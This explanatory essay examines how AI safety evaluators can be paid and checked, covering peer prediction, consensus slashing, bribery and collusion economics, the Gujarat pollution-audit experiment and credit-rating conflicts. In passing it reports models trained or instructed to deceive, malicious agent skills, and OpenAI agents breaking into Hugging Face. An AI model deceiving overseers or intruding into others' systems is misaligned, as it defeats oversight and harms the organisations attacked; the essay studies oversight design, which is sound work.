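If she reports danger, the estimated probability that the second evaluator will too rises from 10% to 40%. She scores log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, if the second evaluator does report danger, and log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41, if the second evaluator says "safe". She averages 0.31 by reporting honestly. She would average −0.14 by saying "safe", because that report lowers the estimated probability of a second danger report when she believes it has risen. She therefore does better by telling the truth, even though she expects to be in the minority.

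*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this method to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is, first without help and then after reading one of the other answers. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to judge.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. It was then trained to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which were computed without correct answers, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge did.

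A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could tell honest models from models instructed to deceive. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times, though it took roughly twice as much computing as direct judging. The models earned scores rather than money, so the results are weak evidence of how human evaluators with stakes would behave.

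The theory's guarantees also require either shared beliefs or a large group. Under one theorem, if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. A second theorem allows different starting beliefs but requires a large group. Suppose that in the example above, people's initial probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. To guarantee with 95% confidence that nobody could gain more than 0.1 points by lying, the formula requires nearly 1,400 participants and as many experts. A smaller group might do well in practice, but an AI model seldom has more than a handful of evaluators.

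Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover one participant lying while the others stay honest, and that collusion needs further research. In their training experiment, one participant in four was deceptive. A deceptive majority is a problem in principle, because the method measures only how well reports predict other reports. If three out of four evaluators tell the same lie, a predictor who has learned their habits will find the lie more useful than the truth for predicting their reports. An expert with some independent knowledge of the subject might resist this, but the theorems don't rely on such knowledge, so they can't guarantee that the expert would.

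Peer prediction may not protect the evaluator who reported 45 either. If nobody else can get the model to perform as well, the number alone is little help in predicting what the others will report. A detailed report that explains which tasks need special tools could be more useful, because it could help the expert predict which ones the other evaluators would miss. Qiu and colleagues expect well-informed answers to have this advantage, because someone who understands a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

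### Waiting for the outcome

Another option is to pay evaluators according to what happens later. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines this with consensus in a system called SIGIL. At least five auditors vote on whether a "skill", a package of instructions and tools for an AI agent, is safe to publish. The system weights votes by reputation and approves the skill if at least 60% of the weighted vote is in favor.

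SIGIL first pays for agreement. An auditor on the winning side earns a share of the base reward proportional to its reputation, from nothing at 0 to the full reward at 1,000. An auditor on the losing side forfeits twice the full base reward. New auditors start with a reputation of 100, so they earn a tenth of the base reward when they agree and lose 20 times as much when they don't. Ignoring fees, a new auditor must be on the winning side more than 95% of the time to break even, while one with the highest reputation needs about 67%.

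If somebody later presents evidence that an approved skill is malicious, the system can order a new audit. If the new audit reverses the verdict, each auditor who approved the skill is liable for twice the base reward. The person who brought the evidence gets 30% of this money, the original dissenters share 40%, and the system's treasury keeps the rest.

The refund does not always cover an honest dissenter's losses. If four auditors approved a malicious skill and one objected, the objector first loses two base rewards and later receives 3.2. If three approved it and two objected, each objector loses two and receives only 1.2. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though dissenters also gain reputation.

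Leaving reputation gains aside, an auditor who expects four colleagues to approve a malicious skill does better by objecting than by going along only if the chance of a reversal is above 40% for a newcomer, or 58% for an auditor with the highest reputation. Below those thresholds, it is also stable for all auditors to approve everything.

Shen and colleagues report that honest auditing was the best long-run strategy in a 600-round simulation, and that accuracy held steady when 20% to 40% of auditors colluded. In a test on 1,079 real skills, the audit committee's accuracy reached 97.6%. But they assume that the auditors who hold most of the reputation are always honest. This leaves out the case where an honest majority is wrong and the dissenter has looked more carefully.

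Later evidence could correct the mistake in the example of the five scores. If, six months after release, outside researchers got the model to complete 43% of the tasks, the fifth evaluator's score would have been within two points and the other four more than 20 points too low. Paying part of the fee at that stage would reward the extra month of work, but the money would have to stay locked up for much longer than most challenge windows last.

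Rare failures are harder to score. Suppose an evaluator predicts that a model will give dangerous help in one in 10,000 real conversations. An auditor could test the prediction on a random sample of conversations, sealed so that neither the developer nor the evaluator could alter it. But the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. And if the developer withholds a model because of a bad report, there are no real conversations to sample, so an evaluator who raised a false alarm might never be found out.

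Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous help, and whether the released model is still the one the evaluator tested. If the evaluators decide, the system is again judging them by consensus. If the developer decides, it is grading reports about its own product, using conversations that only it can see.

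## Collusion between evaluators and developers

Every method described so far works less well when evaluators have colluded on what to report. They are most likely to collude with the developer.

### Four kinds of collusion

In an explicit bribe, a developer pays an evaluator either for a false report or for an agreement to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) draws this distinction. An evaluator paid to skip a month of work on a model's tools and prompts could sign a report in which every number is true, so it would keep a stake that is slashed only for false statements.

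The exchange can also be unspoken. An evaluator who hopes for next year's contract interprets a borderline finding leniently, and the developer renews the contract. The evaluator may not notice their own bias.

Wohnig and colleagues use "collusion" in a different sense, to mean that a test's author and a model's creator work together to choose questions that suit that model. The reported scores are accurate, but the choice of questions is biased. They add that a test can also favour one model by accident, which makes intent hard to prove.

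Evaluators can also collude among themselves, with or without the developer. If five evaluators each have to run a $90,000 test, they could run it once, submit five slightly different scores and save $360,000.

### The price of a bribe

Let b be the bribe, p the chance of exposure, S the stake, and V the value of the future income that a disgraced evaluator would lose. An evaluator who refuses the bribe keeps V. One who accepts gains b but loses both S and V with probability p. Accepting therefore pays only if

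b > p(S + V)

With the $18 million stake and 10% chance of exposure from the earlier example, and future income worth another $2 million, the evaluator's price is $2 million. (If an exposed evaluator also has to give up the bribe, the price is about $2.2 million.)

Suppose a false "safe" result is worth $50 million to the developer. Let D be this gain and L the developer's own loss if the collusion comes to light. Some bribe will suit both sides whenever

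D > p(S + V + L)

To rule out a deal at a 10% chance of exposure, the evaluator's lost stake, its lost future income and the penalties on the developer must total at least $500 million. The first two come to $20 million, so the penalties would have to be at least $480 million. The developer is probably the only party that could pay them.

Bribing a committee costs more than bribing a single evaluator. If the developer must bribe k members, the simplest estimate of the total price is kp(S + V), or $6 million for three members out of five. The real price may be higher because each extra conspirator might reveal the scheme. If each of the three has an independent 5% chance of doing so, on top of the original 10% chance of exposure, the overall chance rises to about 23% and the total price to $13.7 million, which is still much less than $50 million.

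A bribe can also cost less than the simple estimate. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, studies the bribery of blockchain miners, who would all lose money if an attack succeeded. An attacker can arrange the offer so that each miner's choice barely affects the chance of success, and most of the damage falls on others anyway. A miner then demands much less than the loss the attack will cause. Evaluators might reason the same way about a scandal that discredits a whole registry. A member who expects the others to take bribes will see the resulting loss as unavoidable, so only penalties that depend on the member's own conduct will raise the bribe they demand.

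### When the developer supplies the income

Future income deters bribery when an evaluator's clients want the truth. It does the opposite when the income comes from the developer under test, because an honest report can then cost the evaluator its next contract. Let r be the chance that the developer drops an evaluator after an unfavourable report. If all of V comes from that developer, an honest evaluator expects to lose rV, and the price of a bribe becomes

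p(S + V) − rV

At r = 50%, the price in the example falls from $2 million to $1 million. A more valuable relationship lowers it further. Once V exceeds $4.5 million, the price is negative, so the evaluator would lose money by telling the truth even if nobody offered a bribe. An adjudicator looking for a payment in this unspoken exchange wouldn't find one.

An evaluator with several clients has less to lose by reporting honestly. If the developer supplies a fifth of the evaluator's future income, the evaluator loses 10% of V on average by reporting honestly, the same as by reporting dishonestly. These losses cancel, so only the stake deters dishonesty. If the developer's share is less than a fifth, the risk of losing future income also deters it.

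### Auditors who can be bought

Economists have studied this kind of collusion since the 1980s, mostly with factories and company accounts in mind. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) describes a hierarchy with three levels: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it and an agent the supervisor watches. In his example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, since the engineer gains nothing by lying.

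With hidden payments, the worker can share the proceeds of a good report with the engineer, who then under-reports faults. If the principal has no other measure of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal is better off not hiring one. If a later outcome depends on quality, the principal can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the information.

OpenAI's policy is that payment never depends on the result, which makes it a fixed salary in Tirole's sense. This removes the open incentive to lie but leaves the hidden ones. Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be favours rather than money, and argues that long relationships make them easier to enforce. He sees this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Embedding evaluators in a developer's offices creates this kind of long relationship.

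Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, add a second auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, while external auditors are expensive and are assumed never to collude. The best contract may then call for random external audits. Heavier penalties also let the manager offer a larger bribe, because the manager has more to lose from an honest audit. They find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free.

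A fine on an AI developer can encourage or discourage bribery, depending on what it punishes. A $30 million fine that follows an honest "unsafe" report raises D from $50 million to $80 million, which also raises the largest bribe worth offering. A $30 million fine for proven collusion raises L instead, which makes a bribe less attractive.

The assumption that an external auditor never colludes is a strong one. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) drop it and treat both auditors as equally corruptible.

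| Model | Side payments | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Tirole | The principal can't see them or write contracts about them | None |
| Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993 | The manager can bribe the internal auditor | External, and always honest |
| Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996 | The agent can make binding offers to both auditors | As corruptible as the first |

In the 1996 model, the principal sends both auditors at the same time and compares their reports. If the reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and earns a reward, while the liar pays a penalty:

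| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor tells the truth | Neither gets anything extra | First: reward; second: bribe minus penalty |
| First auditor lies | First: bribe minus penalty; second: reward | Each gets a bribe |

It is an equilibrium for both auditors to be honest if the penalty is at least as large as the bribe, and it is not an equilibrium for both to lie if the reward is larger than the bribe. An agent with $50 million to gain can offer each auditor at most $25 million, so a reward and a penalty slightly above $25 million would meet both conditions. A penalty of that size is about five times METR's net assets at the end of 2024, though the penalty in the model can also be disgrace or prison. The principal pays the reward out of the money that the truthful report recovers. A public registry of AI evaluators would recover nothing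 unless it could fine the developer.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A briber in a consensus system may not have to pay anything. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), which credits the idea to Andrew Miller, considers a scheme in which people vote on a fact and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward P. The attacker promises P plus a small extra amount, ε, to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. If the promise persuades most people to vote for the false answer, they are in the majority and the attacker owes them nothing.

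Suppose five evaluators vote on whether a model is safe, and it isn't. The table shows what one evaluator receives:

| | You vote "unsafe" | You vote "safe", no bribe | You vote "safe", with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "unsafe" | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Most others vote "safe" | 0 | P | P |

Voting "safe" pays more in both rows once the bribe is offered. (If the other four split evenly, either vote earns P.) An evaluator needn't believe that the attack will succeed, because the briber covers the loss if it fails. So everyone who cares only about money votes "safe", "safe" wins, and the briber owes nothing. If P is $200,000 and ε is $1,000, the most the briber could have to pay is $402,000, when two evaluators take the offer and three refuse.

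The voters must believe that the briber would pay. A program on a blockchain can assure them by holding the money and releasing it automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) provides working, open-source code for three such bribery markets aimed at Ethereum's validators. Its game-theoretic model calculates a theoretical best price of 9.23 ETH, or about $34,000, for persuading a validator to leave the network.

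A developer that openly offered AI evaluators a bribe would incriminate itself. It could achieve much the same by promising to compensate any evaluator who gave its model a good report and then lost money through consensus slashing. The promise might look like ordinary insurance against an unfair penalty, so any registry that slashes outliers would need to forbid developers from covering evaluators' losses.

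One of the three defences Buterin examines has each round of voting decide who earned the reward in the previous round. This is meant to force an attacker to corrupt every future round as well. But if the attacker actually pays to corrupt one distant round, voters in the round before it expect the false answer to win and have reason to vote for it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present one.

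A simpler defence, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, makes voters post large deposits and puts more of the deposit at risk when the vote is close. The promised bribe then has to cover the deposit too. If each evaluator staked $18 million, a briber facing five evaluators would have to promise each one more than $18.2 million and be able to pay two of them, or about $36.4 million in total. This excludes poor attackers, but a developer with $50 million to gain could still afford it and would still pay nothing if the bribe succeeded.

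In the third defence, voters coordinate so that slightly more than half vote for the truth and the rest collect the bribe. The group earns a lot this way. But each voter earns more by switching to the bribed answer, and if enough of them switch, the false answer wins.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that bribery faces a natural obstacle because somebody usually stands to lose what the briber gains and can make a counter-offer. Only the losing bidder pays, so a failed bribe could be ruinous. For an AI evaluation, the most likely counter-bidder is a rival developer, who wants "unsafe" to win whether or not it is true. Members of the public who might be harmed by an unsafe model have no comparable fund. A reply to the post describes a defence that doesn't need a rich opponent, in which voters on the winning side split a fixed sum and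 can appeal. They may then profit by forcing appeals until the briber runs out of money.

The attack assumes that voters care only about money. Buterin observes that bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because enough people are altruistic. A few named evaluators with reputations to protect may well resist it too. But in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, a follow-up from the same year, he concludes that a large enough attacker can still exploit consensus schemes.

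### What makes collusion harder

Random assignment, which researchers have tested on environmental auditors in India, discourages the unspoken exchange of leniency for future contracts. If a developer can't choose its next evaluator, it can't reward leniency with a contract, and r falls towards zero. Random assignment does little against an explicit bribe, because the developer can make its offer after the draw. It also works poorly with a small pool, because a developer that deals with only four evaluators can build relationships with all of them. The developer can still reward a lenient evaluator with donations, early access or jobs for the evaluator's staff.

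Sending several evaluators can create the prisoner's dilemma that Kofman and Lawarrée describe, but the evaluators must not communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. Communication and repeated meetings are both serious problems in a field with few evaluators. The auditors in their model also observe the truth without error, while two honest AI evaluations often disagree, so equal access matters. If one evaluator had employee-level access for a month and the other had an API for four days, the one who lied could blame the contradiction on the difference in access.

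Two full evaluations may be too expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal could send the second auditor only some of the time. A heavier penalty doesn't by itself make up for rarer checks. Collusion survives if the auditors always know which of them came first, or never know. Collusion stops if the principal sometimes tells the second auditor that they are second, without telling the agent. That auditor knows that the first one has already lied and that exposing the lie earns a reward, so they demand a larger bribe than the agent can profitably pay. A registry could copy this by commissioning occasional repeat evaluations and sometimes giving the second evaluator the first one's report.

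How much repeated audits help also depends on whether a corrupt auditor can forge evidence or only hide it. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that audit frequency makes no difference if auditors can hide evidence but not forge it. Signed server receipts would make forgery difficult and leave concealment as the main risk. On Kessler's result, money would then be better spent on making audits more accurate than on making them more frequent.

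A secret committee is harder to bribe because the developer doesn't know whom to approach. If a registry secretly draws five reviewers from a pool of 20, a developer has to bribe ten of the 20 for an even chance of controlling the majority. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one does is 40%. But the developer can cut the cost by paying only those who later prove that they were on the committee and voted as agreed. Commit-reveal makes this easier, since members eventually publish their votes. Secrecy works much better for people who review transcripts than for people who run tests, because a developer will almost certainly notice who is using its unreleased model.

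Leniency for the first to confess makes conspirators afraid of each other. Suppose an evaluator has taken a bribe of $2.5 million, with $20 million in stake and future income at risk. At a 10% chance of exposure, its expected gain is $500,000. If the first to confess returns the bribe but keeps the $20 million, confessing is the better choice once the evaluator puts the chance of exposure above 12.5%. The possibility that an accomplice will confess first could easily raise it that far. Adding a reward of more than $500,000 would make confessing the better choice even at 10%. With a bribe of $10 million, however, leniency alone would be enough only if the chance of exposure exceeded 50%.

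An evaluator that confesses may lose its income, since other developers may avoid one known for reporting its clients. The reward for confessing also needs an upper limit. Kofman and Lawarrée keep it below the agent's gain, because otherwise the auditor and the agent could stage a case and share the profit, much like a cheat who challenges itself. Confessions must also be backed by other evidence, or an evaluator could threaten to invent a bribe. If the collusion was unspoken, nobody can confess to it, because there was no agreement to reveal.

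Rewarding whistleblowers may be the cheapest of these safeguards. The calculations above treat an evaluator as one person who would lose the whole stake, but an employee who reports a bribe loses only a job. A reward of a tenth of an $18 million stake would be $1.8 million, or nine years' pay at $200,000 a year. The developer's employees are just as useful, since they would know about a swapped checkpoint even if the evaluator had been deceived. Both groups' confidentiality agreements would need an exception for reports to the adjudicator.

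### Can score discrepancies reveal collusion?

Wohnig and colleagues claim that PeerBench can detect collusion and cherry-picking by comparing scores from different validators. They present no experiment that tests this, and they call for game-theoretic work on the platform's security.

The claim is plausible when one evaluator cheats and the others repeat the same test independently. If four evaluators give a model scores of 59, 60, 60 and 61 and the fifth gives it 70, the fifth score needs explaining. But PeerBench's contributors write different tests, and honest contributors will give different scores to a model that is good at algebra and poor at translation, so a test built to favour one model may look just like a specialist's test. Wohnig and colleagues recognise that contributors can pick favourable questions if they write them after a model appears. The safest remedy is to finish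 the tests before the model's release and test all models at once, but their prototype prioritises scoring new models immediately.

Comparing the scores each evaluator gives its clients with those it gives non-clients would be more informative. If an evaluator scores its client's models eight points higher than other evaluators do, but agrees with them about rival models, an investigation is justified. This works only if the evaluators have different clients.

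If five evaluators depend on the same developer, each may inflate its score by ten points without communicating with the others. Their scores might then be 69, 70, 70, 71 and 70, and comparing them would reveal no discrepancy. A sixth evaluator who honestly reports 60 would appear dishonest. Cartels often collapse because members defect, but a rule that slashes evaluators for deviating from the consensus would punish any member who did.

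Detecting a shared bias requires a measurement from someone who doesn't rely on the developer for payment or access, such as a publicly funded institute or researchers who test the model after release. PeerBench's server compares scores with external benchmarks, which could serve this purpose if the benchmark questions haven't leaked.

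## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Most AI evaluators rely on the developer for payment, access or both. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators' funding as a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess. This reliance can bias what the public reads about a model even if no evaluator lies or takes a bribe.

### How an honest report can mislead

A developer can bias the result by choosing the evaluator, even if every evaluator reports honestly and there are no grounds for slashing. Suppose five evaluators would each test a model for dangerous answers. On average they would report a rate of 20%, but some are stricter than others, and their results have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A developer that hired one at random would get 20% on average, while one that used earlier reports to pick the most lenient would get about 15.4%, because the lowest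 of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

Payment matters most where evaluators must use judgement, such as when deciding whether a shortcut counts as cheating. A fee too small to cover a thorough test will probably buy a superficial one. The developer also sets the schedule. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

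California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators worry about whether they will be given access again, and she suspects they leave things out of their reports to keep their access and contracts. Her account in Jefferson Public Radio is second-hand, and she names no evaluator or omitted finding. But Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators, also describe implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead an evaluator to lose access to future models.

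Free access can create this pressure even without a fee. METR has disclosed that getting free tokens and working with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. According to NPR, METR also disclosed that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

Other ties are commercial. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts.

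Readers may also judge a benchmark without knowing who paid for it. Epoch AI, a research group, released a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. It did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, though not to a held-out set. None of this proved the score wrong.

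### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR says it takes no fees from AI companies, but it depended on OpenAI for the evidence.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports friction inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, says he warned that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry.

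Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it is still committed to outside evaluation.

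OpenAI had suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside researcher. Balesni says the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the records of the attack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. OpenAI also objected to the researchers' use of Signal, a messaging app it had not approved, but told The Wall Street Journal that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

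All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had earlier asked the company to remove this access. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

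The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but the dismissals could make evaluation harder either way. Korbak says the three have heard from former colleagues who are now afraid to talk to third parties. If employees avoid an evaluator, its report can leave out the most important information even when everything in it is accurate.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on what staff may tell auditors. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. A rule like this protects employees who talk to evaluators, but it can also keep evaluators from learning about an important risk. For example, the three OpenAI researchers had been warning about new architectures that could make models harder to monitor.

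### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment and selection affect reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions. The plants chose and paid their auditors, although an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

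Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
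- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges did not compete for the same plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

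To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading, or back-check, for each pollutant. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks so that they could average across pollutants. The average kept plus and minus signs, so an auditor's errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. The auditors had mostly reported readings just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention.

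| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors than back-checks showed compliance, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

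The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some auditors still cheated, as the last two rows show.

The same audit firms behaved differently depending on who hired them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one. Screening auditors for honesty would have missed this, because the same firm could be fairly honest at one plant and dishonest at another.

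The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator tends to reserve its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

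The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the reduction, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

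Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether any would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues expect that none would have. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the tests.

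The evidence on accuracy pay is slightly better, because the pay started a year later. When it did, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends. But all plants under the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They caution that the results might fade over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose. Plants pay a fixed fee. The paper says that the state adopted the tested reforms but gives no details of back-checks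 or accuracy pay in the new scheme.

### Rating agencies and emissions tests

Critics of private AI auditing often cite the credit rating agencies. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 crash, banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused the top rating. Statistical studies of rating agencies are less clear-cut than this account.

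In 1974, Standard and Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for bond ratings and began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings before and after the change with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, which serve as a benchmark because Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

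*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better than investor-paid agencies at predicting defaults, and interprets their higher ratings as better informed. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator may likewise share more information with it, so a favourable report could reflect either bias or better evidence.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors are also biased, in favour of their clients' positions. Scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the effect. If insurers paid for AI evaluations, as some people propose, evaluators might favour the insurers' interests.

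More competition among raters doesn't reliably improve their work either. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose as a third agency, Fitch, grew in the market they had dominated. Their ratings also matched the market's view of risk less closely and became worse at predicting defaults. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

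The effect of competition may depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, another agency, gained it.

Vehicle inspections give clearer evidence that competition encourages leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. This is a correlation, but facilities have a plain incentive to be lenient, since most drivers want a pass. More AI evaluators could create the same pressure if developers choose among them.

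### Remedies proposed for AI

The proposals for AI evaluation mostly try to take at least one decision away from the developer:

| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers learn about money and personal ties | Payment, selection and access |
| Editorial control | The evaluator decides what to publish | Who gets invited back |
| Several evaluators | Readers can compare reports | Which evaluators take part |
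| Pooled funding | A fund pays the evaluators and may choose them | Access, and perhaps the fund itself |
| Public funding | Taxpayers pay | Access |
| Assignment by a third party | Someone else chooses the evaluator | Access and, if it pays directly, informal rewards |

Disclosure is the easiest option to adopt and changes the least. Brundage and colleagues also suggest limiting the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client. Comparable limits in other fields are 10% or 15%. An evaluator paid equally by all its clients would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be enough developers of frontier models. The evaluator could take on other clients, but it would need to keep its auditing separate from any consulting.

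More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and access for several evaluation groups, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own safety staff. A second evaluator might publish what the first left out, but probably not if both worry that the company won't invite them back.

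Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million based on their 2025 figures. At $200,000 per evaluation, the smallest contribution would pay for about 50 evaluations. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled funding.

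Brundage and colleagues see promise in having regulators or insurers pay evaluators, but don't recommend a specific model because there is so little evidence. They want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Expertise, secrecy and control of the pool

Random assignment needs enough qualified people to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If only two organisations can properly test a model's knowledge of virology, choosing between them at random won't make the evaluation much more independent, and assigning a generalist may produce a worse report. The best-qualified people have often worked at AI companies and may still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees as subcontractors for a narrow technical task, while someone without shares in the company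 leads the audit.

Scholl also objects that auditors who get work by lottery gain nothing from being better, so they lack the competition that supporters of licensed private auditors expect to produce better tests. A fund could give more work to evaluators with better records, though someone would have to judge their evaluations. Frequent rotation also wastes time when a client is hard to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest that complex audits may need assignments longer than a year, and longer assignments would probably suit embedded AI evaluators too.

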